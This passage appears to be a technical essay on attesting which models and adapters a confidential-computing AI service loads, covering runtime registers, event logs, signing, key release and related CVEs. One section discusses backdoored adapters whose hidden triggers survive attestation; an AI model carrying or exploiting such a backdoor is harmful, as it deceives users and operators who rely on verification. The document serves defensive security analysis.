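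- If a user accepts a shared key after checking the platform, an Omega instance with the configuration the user checked really did establish that key, and the attacker doesn't know it.
- If a user accepts a short report on a request that requires a particular application, model, data and policy, Omega had already computed that result for that request with those components. The attacker knows neither the request nor the result.

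For the hospital, the second property means that nobody on the network can pass off an answer produced with one adapter as the product of another.

The proof assumes that the VM's and GPU's hardware evidence works correctly and that Omega has a secure, attested connection to the registry. It doesn't cover availability, since an attacker who controls the network can always block messages. Bodea and colleagues modeled the platform check and the agent's execution separately, so the automated proof doesn't cover the two combined.

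The proof also leaves out the software that carries out the protocol. It treats computing a result with a given adapter as a single step that can't go wrong. In the real system, one model server holds all the adapters for a base model and processes requests from several agents in a batch. If a bug made the server apply another agent's adapter, the orchestrator would presumably still report the adapter it had asked for, so the report would be wrong even though the proof was valid.

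The prototype also lacked isolation between privilege levels, and Bodea and colleagues ran their experiments without trusted boot, the measured start-up sequence that begins with the monitor. They separately estimated the overhead that isolation would add and found it negligible, so their performance results are still useful. But the main purpose of the privilege levels is to stop a malicious agent from reaching the orchestrator and changing its stored hashes, and the experiments provide no evidence that they would.

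### Four conditions for relying on the loader

Checking the platform once is safe only under certain conditions, and recent software flaws show how each can fail.

Every artifact has to pass through the loader. vLLM's command for adding an adapter to a running server is an obvious way around it. Once an operator enables the command with the VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING setting, any program that can reach it and supply the right credentials can add an adapter the loader has never seen. According to vLLM, its API key leaves many other sensitive functions on the same server unprotected, so setting a key isn't enough to secure the server. The measured configuration should either turn the command off or let only the loader reach it. Otherwise, the server can answer patients with an unapproved adapter while every statement from the loader remains true, because the loader reports only on files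 it was given.

A host can also make software skip a check. Kata Containers, open-source software that runs containers inside lightweight VMs, verifies the configuration data that the host supplies at launch. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-58354* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, a malicious host could make the software skip that verification on Intel TDX machines by causing selected disk operations to fail. The host could then run any program and have it pass attestation as a harmless one. Version 3.21.0 fixed the flaw. A loader should refuse to continue when it can't complete a check, just as it does when a check fails.

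**This approach depends on nobody being able to alter the loader after launch.** The processor measured the loader at launch, so a quote taken after a change would usually show the same hash. In April 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-41326* (2026) reported that a gap in Kata's rules for copying files let the host write anywhere in the guest's workload image and overwrite programs there. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-41326* confirms that this affected confidential VMs. If the loader were among the overwritten programs, the replacement could approve anything and sign the statements with a key the hospital already trusted. A less severe flaw, which OSV's *CVE-2026-64676* (2026) rates as medium, let the host tamper with a confidential VM's memory through management commands that lacked an authorization check.

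Attacks can also come from inside the VM. The IETF asks designers to isolate the program that measures from the program it measures, so that the measured program can't forge evidence about itself. Unlike an adapter, which is only numbers, a tool or an agent is code, and if it runs next to the loader with the same privileges, it could modify the loader.

**The loader's private key never leaves the VM.** A quote shows that the loader had the key, but not that nobody else has a copy. The key could leak through a debugging log, a memory dump, a backup or a physical attack. Whoever obtained it could run any model on any computer and sign statements that the hospital's approved adapter was in use. The hospital would also have reason to doubt every genuine statement made since the leak, because forged ones would look the same.

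*TEE Anchor* (2026) discusses this danger for encrypted connections, where an attacker may try to pose as a protected machine by relaying its genuine evidence. If the evidence covers the server's certificate, the attack requires a leak of either the certificate's private key or the key that signs the evidence. Evidence that covers only a random challenge protects less, because the attacker can forward the challenge to a genuine machine and return its reply.

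Short-lived keys limit the damage. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) binds the evidence to a public value that the server generates for a single connection, so evidence for one connection can't authenticate another. A loader's signing key has to last longer, because the verifier saves it to check later statements. Replacing the key daily, with a new quote for each key, would probably be a reasonable compromise.

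**The platform evidence is recent enough.** The IETF points out that a machine can change immediately after it produces evidence, so some staleness is unavoidable and a policy can only set how old the evidence may be. Restarts are fairly easy to handle if the loader keeps its private key only in memory, because a restart erases the key and customers have to check the new one.

A newly discovered vulnerability is harder to handle. Suppose researchers find a serious flaw in the processor's firmware in May. The hospital's March check was correct at the time, and no hash has changed since, but the hospital is now sending patient data to a machine it would reject if it checked again. In Li and colleagues' design, both parties' verifiers consult Intel's current security data and withhold secrets from an outdated host until an up-to-date one attests, including after Google Cloud restarts a machine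 for maintenance. Omega checks the platform once per user and leaves the user to decide when to check again.

Mistakes in handling the random challenge can also make old evidence look new. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports such a gap in an open-source project that supplies verifier software. A verifier that doesn't compare the challenge in a quote with the one it sent could accept a quote recorded before someone replaced the loader with an older, vulnerable version.

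The loader's stored hashes can go stale too. A challenge shows only how recently the loader signed a statement, and the hash in it may be weeks older. The IETF makes the signer responsible for ensuring such values are still correct. If Omega hashes an adapter on its first use and something later changes the copy in memory, the reports will still show the original hash. A loader should therefore make its admitted copies read-only where it can, and hash an adapter again whenever the server reloads it from storage.

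### When the platform needs a new attestation

Customers need a new platform attestation, with new hardware evidence, when a changed component can alter the loader, make statements on the loader's behalf or decide which artifact acts on a request. If the loader can examine the component completely as data, a new statement from the loader is enough.

| Change | New platform attestation? | Reason |
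|---|---|---|
| Firmware, kernel or GPU driver | Yes | It can interfere with the loader or with weights in use |
| Loader | Yes | Every later statement depends on its code |
| Serving engine, such as a new version of vLLM | Yes | It decides which adapter each request uses |
| Policy whose hash is in the quote | Yes | The quote no longer describes the rules in force |
| Restart or move to another machine | Yes | The loader has a new key |
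| Security warning about the processor | Yes | The verifier's decision may change even though the software hasn't |
| New or updated adapter | No | The loader hashes and checks it |
| Fine-tuned model for the same engine | No, unless it brings its own code | The engine treats the weights as data |
| New index snapshot | No | The loader can check it as data |

NVIDIA's recommended design makes a similar distinction. The workload image contains the inference server and the start-up code. The image can also include the weights as encrypted files, or the service can mount them from encrypted storage or fetch them after boot. NVIDIA warns that changing the guest system, its runtime policy or the configuration of the key-release service can change the evidence and therefore the decision to release a key.

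Updates to the lower layers are especially disruptive in Omega. The monitor contains the expected hashes of the firmware and the operating layer, so updating either one means building a new monitor, which has a new hardware measurement. But including the hashes in the monitor prevents an operator from quietly substituting a different operating layer.

Customers should treat a new serving engine as a change of platform, even though Omega can measure the engine separately. Omega starts the engine after boot, in the lowest privilege level, so an operator could replace it and report its new hash without restarting the VM. The engine can't tamper with the loader, but it determines whether the adapter the loader reports is used to produce the answer. Its hash therefore needs a reference value from someone who has examined the code.

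### A measured model can still have a backdoor

Bodea and colleagues list the attacks that Omega is meant to stop and the defense against each. The defense against model backdoors, which are hidden behaviors set off by a trigger, is "model attestation". They say attestation ensures that agents and users get the intended model, which prevents the deployment of versions with backdoors.

This is correct if somebody has swapped a sound model for a bad copy, because the copy has a different hash and the user can reject the result. But their list puts the backdoor under attacks by model providers. A provider who plants a backdoor during training also publishes the model's hash, so the backdoored model matches its reference value and attestation will confirm it as the intended model on every request.

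The threat model contains the same gap. Omega treats models, adapters and tools as untrusted until it has measured them, then assumes that each behaves "according to its attested measurement". But the measurement is a hash, and a hash doesn't specify how a model should behave. A reader can go from a short program's hash to its source code and work out what the program will do, but nobody can work out what an adapter will do by reading its 42 million weights.

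Omega's rules on tool calls provide a partial defense. They can prevent a backdoored model from sending files to a stranger, but not from giving a patient a false answer.

Adapters make the problem more pressing because they are small and easy to share. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) describes them moving through public repositories, storage buckets and container images into production, usually without the signing or scanning that ordinary software gets. It lists vetting, signing and security evaluation as separate precautions. A two-layer system can enforce the signing and record that an evaluation took place, but someone still has to do the evaluation, and it can easily miss a backdoor whose trigger the tester doesn't know.

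Another approach is to measure a safeguard and leave the model private. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes an attested public program that runs a developer's private agent and passes all its inputs and outputs through a known filter. Each response comes with hardware evidence that the filter ran. This suits a developer who won't reveal the agent. The evidence is accurate about what it covers, but it identifies only the filter, so a harmful answer that the filter misses still comes with valid evidence.

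Identifying a model precisely still helps after something goes wrong. If researchers find a backdoor in an adapter, the operator can block its hash everywhere and use the loader's signed statements to see which customers had loaded it and when.

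## Recording later loads in runtime registers and event logs

An attacker who takes over the loader in June can use the key the hospital already trusts to sign a new account of what it loaded in April. A runtime register makes this rewriting detectable because software in the VM can add a hash to the register but can't remove one, and every quote includes the register's current value.

### How a register accumulates a history

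The operation that adds a hash is called extend:

R_new = H(R_old || H(event))

H is a hash function, || joins two byte strings end to end, and the event describes something that happened, such as "loaded adapter A". The new value replaces the old one, so the register stays the same size however many events it covers.

Suppose the loader records A and then B, and an attacker later wants to hide B. No command sets the register back to its value after A. The attacker could search for another event that turns the current value into the earlier one, or for a different list of events that ends at the current value. Either search requires finding an input that produces a chosen hash. With a sound 384-bit hash, that takes about 2³⁸⁴ guesses, far too many to try, so B stays in the record until the VM restarts.

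Intel's TDX specification (2025) gives each confidential VM four runtime registers, which start at zero and use the SHA-384 hash. A separate register holds the launch measurement and cannot change once the VM is built. The quote covers all five registers.

Since version 6.16, Linux has presented the registers to programs inside the VM as files. According to the Linux kernel documentation (2025), reading a file returns the register's current value, and writing exactly 48 bytes to it, the hash of an event, extends the register. The file for the launch measurement is read-only. The kernel receives only the hash and no description of the event, so the program that writes the hash has to keep the event log, the ordered list of entries that explains the register's value.

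Of the four registers, the firmware standard uses registers 0 to 2 to record the firmware and the start of the operating system. This leaves register 3 for whatever loads afterwards. The developer Jean-Philippe Brucker listed the standard's assignments in the discussion of *Unified Measurement Register ABI for TVMs* (Xing, 2024), which proposed an earlier version of this interface.

Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running containers in confidential VMs, can record runtime events in an event log and a runtime register. The project's *Runtime Attestation* (2026) explains that an operator first turns the feature on in the VM's start-up settings. A workload can then send a short message to the attestation agent, a program in the same VM. The message has three text fields: domain, operation and content. The agent adds an entry to its event log and extends a register, usually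 register 3 on TDX. When a verifier asks for evidence, the agent sends the log with the quote, and the project's verifier, Trustee, compares the two. An adapter loader could put its own name in the domain field, "load" in the operation field, and the manifest's hash and a serial number in the content field.

### Platforms with and without runtime registers

Arm's version of confidential VMs, called CCA, resembles Intel's. It has one register for the initial measurement and four that software can extend, according to Mujawar (2026), who proposed Linux support for CCA in April 2026.

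AMD SEV-SNP has no runtime registers. Its attestation report contains a hash of the VM's initial state, which can include the kernel and its start-up instructions but nothing that loads later (Galanou, Lubitz et al., *Full Trust Alchemist*, 2025).

| Platform | Launch measurement | Registers extendable after launch | Where a loader can record an adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | Yes | Four, SHA-384 | Register 3 |
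| Arm CCA | Yes | Four, SHA-256 or SHA-512 | One of the four |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | None | A virtual TPM, or a log that measured software protects |

A virtual TPM, like the one in Omega's monitor, can fill the gap, but whether its registers can be trusted depends on where it runs. Galanou and colleagues point out that the host typically runs it outside the VM, so the operator could alter the registers, even though the hardware is supposed to keep the operator out. A newer AMD design, SVSM, moves the virtual TPM inside the VM's encrypted memory, as Omega does. Galanou and colleagues consider this approach hard to adopt because it requires kernel and firmware changes that standard cloud offerings may not support.

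Their own system doesn't use a TPM. A measured program called the recorder logs events inside the VM, kernel rules stop other programs from writing to the log, and a second program signs extracts for verifiers. This works on ordinary SEV-SNP machines, but an attacker who takes over the recorder can rewrite the log. It therefore lacks the main advantage of a register, such as those on TDX, where an attacker who takes over a loader still can't undo an extension.

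### Why the final value isn't enough

Suppose the loader admits adapters A and B, whose events hash to a and b, starting from a register at zero. The two possible orders give these values:

- A then B: H(H(0 || a) || b)
- B then A: H(H(0 || b) || a)

The server ends up with the same two adapters whichever loads first, but the two register values look unrelated. A verifier that compared the register with a list of reference values would need both on the list. Ten adapters can load in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. For the 1,000 adapters in the example service, the number of orders has more than 2,500 digits, even if each adapter loads only once and never changes.

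Kernel developers argued over this point when *Runtime measurement registers ABI* (Ortiz, 2024) proposed a Linux interface without a log. Cedric Xing, of Intel, thought a log was unnecessary for start-up, because the same things load in the same order each time and a verifier can compare the result with known good values. James Bottomley replied that start-up isn't that constant. He said the developers of Keylime, an open-source attestation system, had found early on that they couldn't define a machine's state by register values and had to read the log. Xing's argument might still hold for a tightly controlled boot sequence, but it can't hold for uploads from 1,000 customers, because they arrive in no fixed order.

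The verifier needs to replay the log, starting from zero, applying each entry in turn and checking that the result matches the value in the quote. If it does, the log is complete and in the right order up to the quote, and the verifier can judge the entries one at a time. The work is proportional to the number of entries, so ten adapters need ten extensions.

### A policy that judges each entry

For the hospital's adapter, the policy might read as follows:

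1. Check the quote's signature and the launch measurements, and take the value of register 3 from it.
2. Start with 48 zero bytes and extend them with each log entry in order. Stop when the result equals the quoted value, and ignore any entries after that. If the log runs out first, reject it.
3. Reject the log if a serial number is missing or appears twice.
4. For each "load" entry under the hospital's identifier, check that the manifest's hash is on the hospital's approved list, then mark that adapter as loaded.
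5. For each "unload" entry, mark the adapter as no longer loaded.
6. Reject any entry of a kind that the policy doesn't define.
7. Accept the service if exactly one adapter is now loaded for the hospital and it is the expected version.

In step 4, the hospital has to decide how to treat a log entry for a mistake that has since been corrected. Suppose someone loaded an unapproved adapter under its identifier on Tuesday and removed it twenty minutes later. The service is in the right state on Wednesday, but the entry will stay in the log until the VM restarts. A policy that rejects any log with a bad entry would keep the hospital offline until then. It is probably better to report separately whether the service is acceptable now and whether it was acceptable throughout. The hospital would then know from the second result that it needs to review Tuesday's answers.

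### Unloading and reloading

Linux already keeps a log of this kind through its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the kernel that hashes files before programs read or run them. IMA records each hash in a list and extends a TPM register. Many of the practical problems with event logs have come up with IMA.

IMA can fail to record a return to an earlier version. It normally skips a measurement it has already recorded, because extending a physical TPM is slow. Sugandhi (2021), a Microsoft developer, gave the example of a security setting that changes from "audit" to "enforcing" and back to "audit". IMA logs the first two states but not the return, so a verifier would wrongly conclude that the setting is still "enforcing". Sugandhi added a build option, IMA_DISABLE_HTABLE, that records duplicates, but it still isn't enabled on every system. In August 2026, Vorel (2026) reviewed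 a correction to a Linux test that had wrongly assumed the option was on.

The same thing could easily happen with adapters. If the hospital moves from version 1 to version 2, finds a problem and goes back to version 1, a log that leaves out repeat loads ends at version 2. The hospital would then reject a service that is running the version it asked for. An operator could also quietly restore a withdrawn version, and the log would still end at the newer one. A loader should therefore record every load, including repeats, and every unload.

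IMA has other limits for this purpose. It works with files, so if the loader decrypts an adapter in memory and never writes it to disk, as in Li and colleagues' design, IMA can record only the encrypted package. A file hash also leaves out the scale and any restrictions set by the server. TDX adds another obstacle because the standard kernel's IMA can use only a TPM, as Gong (2025) noted when proposing a more general version. Intel describes a modified kernel that sends IMA's hashes to the TDX registers in a white paper, but warns that the code may never become part of standard Linux. IMA is still useful for recording the programs around the loader.

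### A log that keeps growing

IMA's log has no maximum length. According to *IMA Event Log* in the IMA documentation, a reasonable configuration produces about 5,000 entries at start-up and can reach 100,000 with use. The example service changes 4,000 artifacts a month. If each change produces one entry for a load and one for an unload, the service adds 8,000 entries a month, or 96,000 a year.

The number of log entries depends heavily on what counts as a load. Servers like S-LoRA constantly move adapters between main memory and the GPU. If the loader logged one such move every second, it would write 86,400 entries a day. It makes more sense to log an adapter when the loader admits it to protected memory, and to use receipts to record which answers used it.

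The IMA documentation recommends that a verifier save the last verified register value and replay only the entries added since. For the example service, a daily check would cover about 270 entries. A new customer has no saved value and needs the whole log, so the operator has to keep the old entries. They can be kept in ordinary storage, because any change to them would make the replay fail. Linux developers are working to reduce the memory that such logs use, and the *Linux-Integrity Archive mirror* lists a January 2026 proposal for trimming old entries from IMA's log.

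Restarting the VM also shortens the log, because it resets the registers to zero. A monthly restart would limit the log in the example to about 8,000 entries, with about three minutes' downtime each time if the VM starts as quickly as the ones that Li and colleagues measured. But the host can restart a VM at any time, including just after an embarrassing incident. The loader's new key will reveal the restart, but the registers will hold no evidence of what happened before it. The hospital or its auditor should therefore fetch and save a quote and the log regularly, though evidence of anything that happened after the last saved quote could still be lost.

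### When the log and the register get out of step

Adding a log entry and extending the register are separate operations, so a quote can occur between them. IMA writes the log entry first, so a quote taken between the two steps comes with a log that has one extra entry. This is harmless because the verifier stops when the replay matches the quote. If the register were extended first, the quote would cover an event missing from the log, and the verifier couldn't tell a brief delay from tampering.

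The verifier also can't treat log entries after the point where the log matches the register value as evidence. The hardware-signed register value doesn't cover them yet, so anyone who can alter the log on its way to the verifier could have added them. For example, an "unload" entry after that point doesn't show that the adapter was unloaded.

For an adapter, the safe order is to write the log entry, extend the register, and only then give the adapter to the model server. If the server got the adapter first, it could answer a patient with an adapter that no quote yet covered. If the loader crashed after writing the entry but before extending the register, replaying the log after the next load would no longer reproduce the register's value. When it restarts, the loader should compare its log with the register and complete any missing extension before doing anything else.

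If several programs use one register, their log entries must be in the same order as their extensions. IMA guarantees this for its own entries because the kernel completes each log entry and its extension before starting the next pair. Since Ortiz proposed an interface in which a program would supply only a hash and a register number, Linux developers have disagreed about whether the kernel should do the same for other programs.

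Bottomley argued that the program should instead hand the kernel the whole log entry and let it perform both steps. There are too few registers for every program to have its own, and programs that shared one would eventually get the order wrong. Xing answered that programs could take turns by locking the log file. Dan Williams, another kernel developer, sided with Bottomley, saying that in his experience kernel developers almost always regret trusting programs to manage something like this correctly.

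They also disagreed about the log's format. Several standards exist, but in one of them, the Canonical Event Log, an event's type determines which of its bytes are hashed. A verifier therefore has to understand every event type just to check that the log is intact. Xing suggested using plain text and hashing each line in full. Bottomley responded with a link to a cartoon about how attempts to replace competing standards produce one more. The version Xing posted in September 2024 included a text log, with a special line recording the register's value at the point where the new log takes over from the firmware's.

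The log had been dropped by March 2025. Xing (2025) explained that a format for all applications was difficult to define and that the kernel didn't have to solve the problem. Bottomley (2025) replied that each program could use its own format, but that programs outside the kernel would struggle to keep the two operations close enough together. Linux 6.16 was released without a log, and the framework described in the Linux kernel documentation's *Measurement Registers* supports only reading and writing the registers. The argument resumed over Arm's registers in April 2026, when Gunthorpe (2026) asked what use extendable measurements would be without a log.

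Bottomley seems right about general-purpose computers, where unrelated programs would compete for the same register. An AI service can avoid most of the problem by letting only one program write to register 3. That program could be the loader, or the Confidential Containers agent acting on the loader's requests. If both wrote to it directly, they would need coordination that the kernel doesn't provide.

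### Entries from a compromised workload

A successful replay shows that nobody has altered the log since its entries went into the register, but not that the entries were true. The Confidential Containers agent accepts arbitrary text from workloads, including in the field that names the domain. If one customer's tool can reach the agent, it can record that the loader has admitted the hospital's approved adapter, and the log will replay successfully even if the adapter isn't there.

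A tool that can write to the register directly could extend register 3 with 48 random bytes and log nothing. The log would then no longer match the register, and all 1,000 customers' verifiers would reject the service until it restarted.

During the 2024 discussion, Xing argued that such malicious programs weren't a practical concern, because a VM that contained one would be untrustworthy anyway. This is reasonable when one organization owns everything in the VM, but in a shared service, treating the whole VM as untrustworthy would let any customer with a faulty tool take everybody else offline. The kernel therefore has to ensure that only the loader can reach the agent or the register. Galanou and colleagues similarly restrict access to their recorder's log with small programs that run inside the kernel. The loader can also sign each entry so that a verifier can distinguish its entries from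 anyone else's.

If an attacker takes over the loader, signatures don't help, and every later entry is suspect. Earlier entries remain sound, which is a good reason to record a tool before starting it. Even if the tool then takes over the whole VM, it can't remove the entry that identifies it, and investigators who obtain a quote and the log before a restart can use that entry to trace the tool.

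### Customer names in a shared log

IMA's entries include each file's full path. In a shared service, a path such as "/adapters/st-marys/oncology-v3" would reveal the hospital's name and what it is working on to 999 other customers. Galanou and colleagues make the same objection to machine-wide logs, which expose each tenant's activity to the others unless somebody filters the logs first.

Separate registers would solve this. Bottomley favors them for parts of a system that don't trust each other, since each part can then replay its own log. But TDX has only one spare register, so it can't give each of the example's 1,000 customers their own.

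Alternatively, the operator could give the hospital the full text of the hospital's own entries and only hashes for the rest. The hospital could still confirm that the log is complete, because a replay needs only the hash of each event. The loader should include a random number in each event so that the hospital can't work out what another entry contains by hashing a guess, such as "St Mary's, oncology, version 3", and looking for a match. The hospital would still see how many changes other customers make and, if it checks often, roughly when.

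If the log shows only bare hashes, the hospital also can't judge what the other entries record. It wouldn't know if another customer had loaded a dangerous tool into the same VM, and it couldn't rule out that one of those entries recorded the replacement of its own adapter. An auditor with access to the full log could check both. The measured loader could instead filter the log and sign an extract for each customer, which is close to what Galanou and colleagues' reporting program does. Extracts reveal the least, but the hospital then has to trust the loader not to leave anything out, and catching omissions was much of the reason for using a register.

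### When a record is enough

A log shows that a bad adapter was loaded, but it doesn't stop the loading. IMA separates recording from blocking. Measurement records a file's hash and lets the program continue, while appraisal compares the hash with a stored one and denies access if they differ. An operator can run measurement without appraisal, in which case the system logs harmful files but still uses them.

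The harm from a bad adapter or tool depends partly on how often a verifier checks the log. If it checks hourly, a bad adapter can stay in use for up to an hour before anyone notices. At the 7.61 requests a second that Sheng and colleagues measured with 2,000 adapters on one GPU, the service would give about 27,000 answers in that hour. One customer's adapter would produce only a small share of them, but a compromised tool that many customers used could affect far more.

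Evidence after the fact is enough when the output can wait for the check. Suppose a law firm has the service summarize 50,000 documents overnight. In the morning, the firm gets an attestation quote, replays the log and confirms that the loader admitted only the approved adapter under the firm's name. If it finds anything else, it discards the summaries and reruns the job, losing some money and a day. A record may also be enough for a company whose employees use the service for internal drafts, where mistakes are easy to correct and the company mainly needs to establish afterwards who was responsible.

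Recording a load isn't enough when somebody acts on the output immediately. A patient may follow the hospital assistant's advice within minutes, and a tool can send a payment or a confidential file before the next attestation quote. The clearest case is a decryption key, which can't be taken back once an unapproved tool has received it. For these uses, the loader has to check each artifact against the admission rules and refuse any that fail before the model server can use them. It should also log refusals, because repeated attempts to load an unapproved adapter are often the first sign that someone has stolen a customer's credentials.

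## Deciding what may load: hash lists, signatures and key release

A loader needs a rule for what to admit, such as hash pinning, signed approval or key release. Hash pinning admits only artifacts whose hashes were fixed in advance. Signed approval admits artifacts approved in a valid statement signed with a named key. With key release, the artifact arrives encrypted, and the loader can't use it until the owner's key service has checked the platform and sent the decryption key.

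### Hash pinning and Modelwrap

The best argument for hash pinning is that nobody can add to the approved set while the service runs. The loader doesn't rely on a signing key that a thief could copy or a court could demand. If a safety team tests an adapter and pins its hash, the service can load that adapter but not a later version, even one from the same trusted supplier.

Tinfoil pins whole models this way, using the block-by-block disk check described earlier. Its preparation tool, Modelwrap, downloads a specific version of a model from Hugging Face and checks the files against Hugging Face's checksums (Tinfoil, 2026). It then packs them into a read-only disk image, built so that anyone who repeats the process gets the same bytes.

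Modelwrap next divides the image into 4 KB blocks and builds a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes in which each hash covers the ones below it. A hash takes up 32 bytes, so one block has room for 128 of them. The hospital's 84 MB adapter would fill 20,480 blocks, and its tree would look like this:

1. The hashes of the 20,480 data blocks fill 160 blocks.
2. The hashes of those 160 blocks need two more blocks.
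3. The hashes of those two fit in a single block.
4. The hash of that single block is the root.

A computer checks one data block by hashing it and then one block on each of the three levels above, which takes four hashes instead of 20,480. Changing any bit of the adapter changes every hash on the path from that bit's block to the root, so a 32-byte root can commit to a 140 GB model.

The Linux kernel's dm-verity feature performs this check whenever a program reads from the disk. If a block doesn't match, the program gets a read error instead of the data. The model server needs no changes, and the checks slow only the initial loading. The quote covers the root, so it commits the machine to particular weights before the machine has read them.

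Owners of private models can build the image themselves and reveal only the root. Customers can then confirm that they're getting the same model each time, although they can't examine it. Owners who also want to hide the weights from Tinfoil can encrypt the disk and give the key only to the attested VM.

Tinfoil argues that checking a signature on the model files isn't enough, because a malicious host could change the disk after the check. This is a good objection to checking a file once and reading it again later, but the problem is the timing of the check, not the use of signatures. dm-verity could enforce a signed root just as strictly as a pinned one, and a loader that reads each file only once also avoids the problem. The main difference between hash pinning and signed approval is whether anyone can approve something new after launch.

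### One root for 1,000 adapters

A Merkle tree can also cover a list of adapters. If four adapters' manifests have the hashes a, b, c and d, the root is:

root = H(H(a || b) || H(c || d))

To prove that the adapter with hash c is on the list, the operator supplies d and H(a || b). The loader combines them with c and compares the result with the root. For 1,000 adapters, the proof takes ten hashes, or 320 bytes. The full list of hashes would be only 32 KB, so the tree saves little space. The tree is useful mainly because the quote has to cover only the root, and because the hospital can check its own entry without receiving the others.

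Adding an adapter to the list adds a hash at the bottom of the tree and changes the hashes above it, including the root. A customer can therefore tell from the root which list is in force.

In Modelwrap's design, a new root requires restarting the VM and giving every customer a new reference value. The example service could save up its 133 daily changes and restart once a night, with about three minutes of downtime, but the hospital might then wait a day for an urgent correction. The loader could instead accept new roots while running. It would need a signature or other proof of who sent each one, and whoever held the signing key could add anything to the list.

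Hash pinning therefore suits the parts that seldom change, such as the base model and its tokenizer.

### Signed approval

Signed approval is much more convenient because the hospital can correct a faulty adapter on a Saturday night without restarting the service or involving the other 999 customers.

Confidential computing has used both kinds of rule for years. Intel's older SGX technology protects a single program instead of a whole VM. An SGX report contains a hash of the program, a hash of the signer's public key, a product number and a security version number. A verifier can require the exact program or accept any sufficiently recent version of a product from a particular signer. The product number matters because a company may use one key to sign many programs, including test versions that nobody should trust with real data.

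Google's Confidential Space, which runs a program on confidential data from several parties, offers a similar choice. A data owner can authorize one program image by its hash, or any image signed with a chosen key. If it authorizes a key, the owner doesn't have to edit its policy for every release.

Microsoft's confidential containers on Azure are the closest precedent for approving additions after launch. The quote covers a policy fixed at launch, but that policy can allow signed additions called fragments. The policy specifies who may sign a fragment, which series it must belong to, its minimum version, and what kinds of rule it may add. A customer who checks the quote therefore knows in advance who can extend the policy.

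A loader could apply the same idea to the hospital's adapters:

| Condition | What the loader requires |
|---|---|
| Signer | The hospital's release key |
| Customer | St Mary's, whose requests alone may use the artifact |
| Artifact type | Adapter, with no executable code |
| Base model | The hash of the approved Llama 3.1 8B weights |
| Minimum version | 7 |
| Expiry | A date no more than 30 days after signing, and still in the future |
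| Contents | Every required file present, with a hash that matches the signed manifest |

The customer condition prevents another company from signing an adapter for the hospital's patients. The type condition prevents anyone from passing off a tool, which is code, as an adapter. A signature in the OpenSSF format can show who signed which files, but the operator must add the conditions about customers, versions and dates. These checks don't determine what the signer can honestly claim about the adapter's training or safety.

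The minimum version prevents rollback, which means reinstalling an old version with a known flaw. This minimum has to increase over time, which is awkward if the quote covers the whole policy. It makes more sense to fix the list of permitted signers at launch and send the minimum version in signed, dated updates. But a confidential VM may keep no state after a restart, so a hostile host could restart it and supply an old update. The loader can limit this attack by rejecting updates more than a day old, or by getting the current minimum directly from the hospital over an authenticated connection.

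Expiry dates also depend on a trustworthy clock. If the VM takes the time from its host, the host can make an expired approval valid again by setting the clock back. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes a defense in a service that runs AI models on users' messages in confidential VMs. Each VM gets an authenticated time when it starts, then counts forward using an AMD counter that the host can't influence. The user's device also sends its time, and the service uses whichever is later.

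### Key release

With key release, the operator can store and copy the hospital's adapter but can't run it. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, from a company that runs containers in confidential VMs, describes the process for a model provider whose customer supplies the infrastructure. For the hospital, it would work like this:

1. The hospital encrypts the adapter and uploads it to the operator's storage.
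2. The hospital gives the key to a key broker, along with a policy that specifies which software may receive it.
3. The service's VM fetches the encrypted adapter and sends its attestation evidence to the broker.
4. The broker checks the evidence and sends the key.
5. The VM decrypts the adapter in protected memory, and the model server loads it.

In Confidential AI's design, the broker also runs in a confidential VM. A workload running different software, or the same software with different start-up options, doesn't get the key. The options matter because a single setting can let a server such as vLLM accept adapters from elsewhere.

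Confidential AI found that launch measurements alone could not distinguish two workloads on the same machine, so any workload could have fetched another's secrets. Its engineers had to give each workload a separate identity. In the example service, though, one loader handles adapters for all 1,000 customers. A quote can show the hospital's broker that the loader is genuine, but the hospital still relies on the loader's code to keep other customers from using its adapter.

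The main advantage of key release is that the owner makes a new decision each time a key is requested. If researchers find a serious flaw in the processor, a key service can refuse keys to the affected machines the same day, without the operator's cooperation. *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, classifies access that depends on an assessed security policy as active enforcement, a step beyond turning on the hardware protection.

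Key release mainly protects the adapter's owner. It does little for patients or other customers, because someone who uploads a malicious adapter will willingly release its key. A service with outside users therefore also needs a hash or signature rule. Encryption alone may not reveal that the host has altered the file, so the loader should also check the decrypted adapter's hash.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

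The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is a proposed open standard for key release. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the confidential computing company OPAQUE released it as a developer preview in September 2026. It is meant for companies that let customers run valuable models on the customers' own infrastructure.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, describes a manifest that identifies the model's weights. The manifest also contains a policy that lists the accepted measurements of the serving software and the required hardware evidence. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key service, both sign the manifest.

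A machine that requests a model's key sends the broker evidence covering the broker's single-use challenge, a measurement of the machine's software and a temporary public key. If the evidence passes every check, the broker encrypts the model's key to that public key, so an attacker who forwards another machine's evidence cannot decrypt the model's key.

The broker also pins the identity of the expected manifest. Otherwise, an attacker could write a lenient manifest, sign it with their own keys and send it with the request, and the signatures would be valid.

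Permission also has to be renewed at regular intervals. If a renewal doesn't arrive in time, the serving software must stop answering and erase the key. Siddique cautions that a Python program marking a key as erased doesn't prove that the key has gone from memory.

The public demonstration tests only the decision logic. It creates a manifest, signs it with both keys and makes two requests. The first reports the approved measurement, and the broker releases a key. The second reports a modified server, and the broker refuses with the message "measurement not in accepted_measurements". Both requests use synthetic, software-generated evidence, and the released key is a placeholder. According to Pogorelec, the broker and the workload run in the same Python process. The accompanying suite of 91 checks also passes, but it uses synthetic certificates for the processor evidence and doesn't verify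 GPU signatures.

OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on confidential AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. Those runs would be much stronger evidence, but the public demonstration doesn't reproduce them. An operator who wants to rely on WCM should repeat the test on its own machines, including a request from a modified server.

Even on real hardware, the broker recognizes only software that somebody has approved. Siddique points out that if the approved application can export the decrypted weights, attestation won't stop it from doing so.

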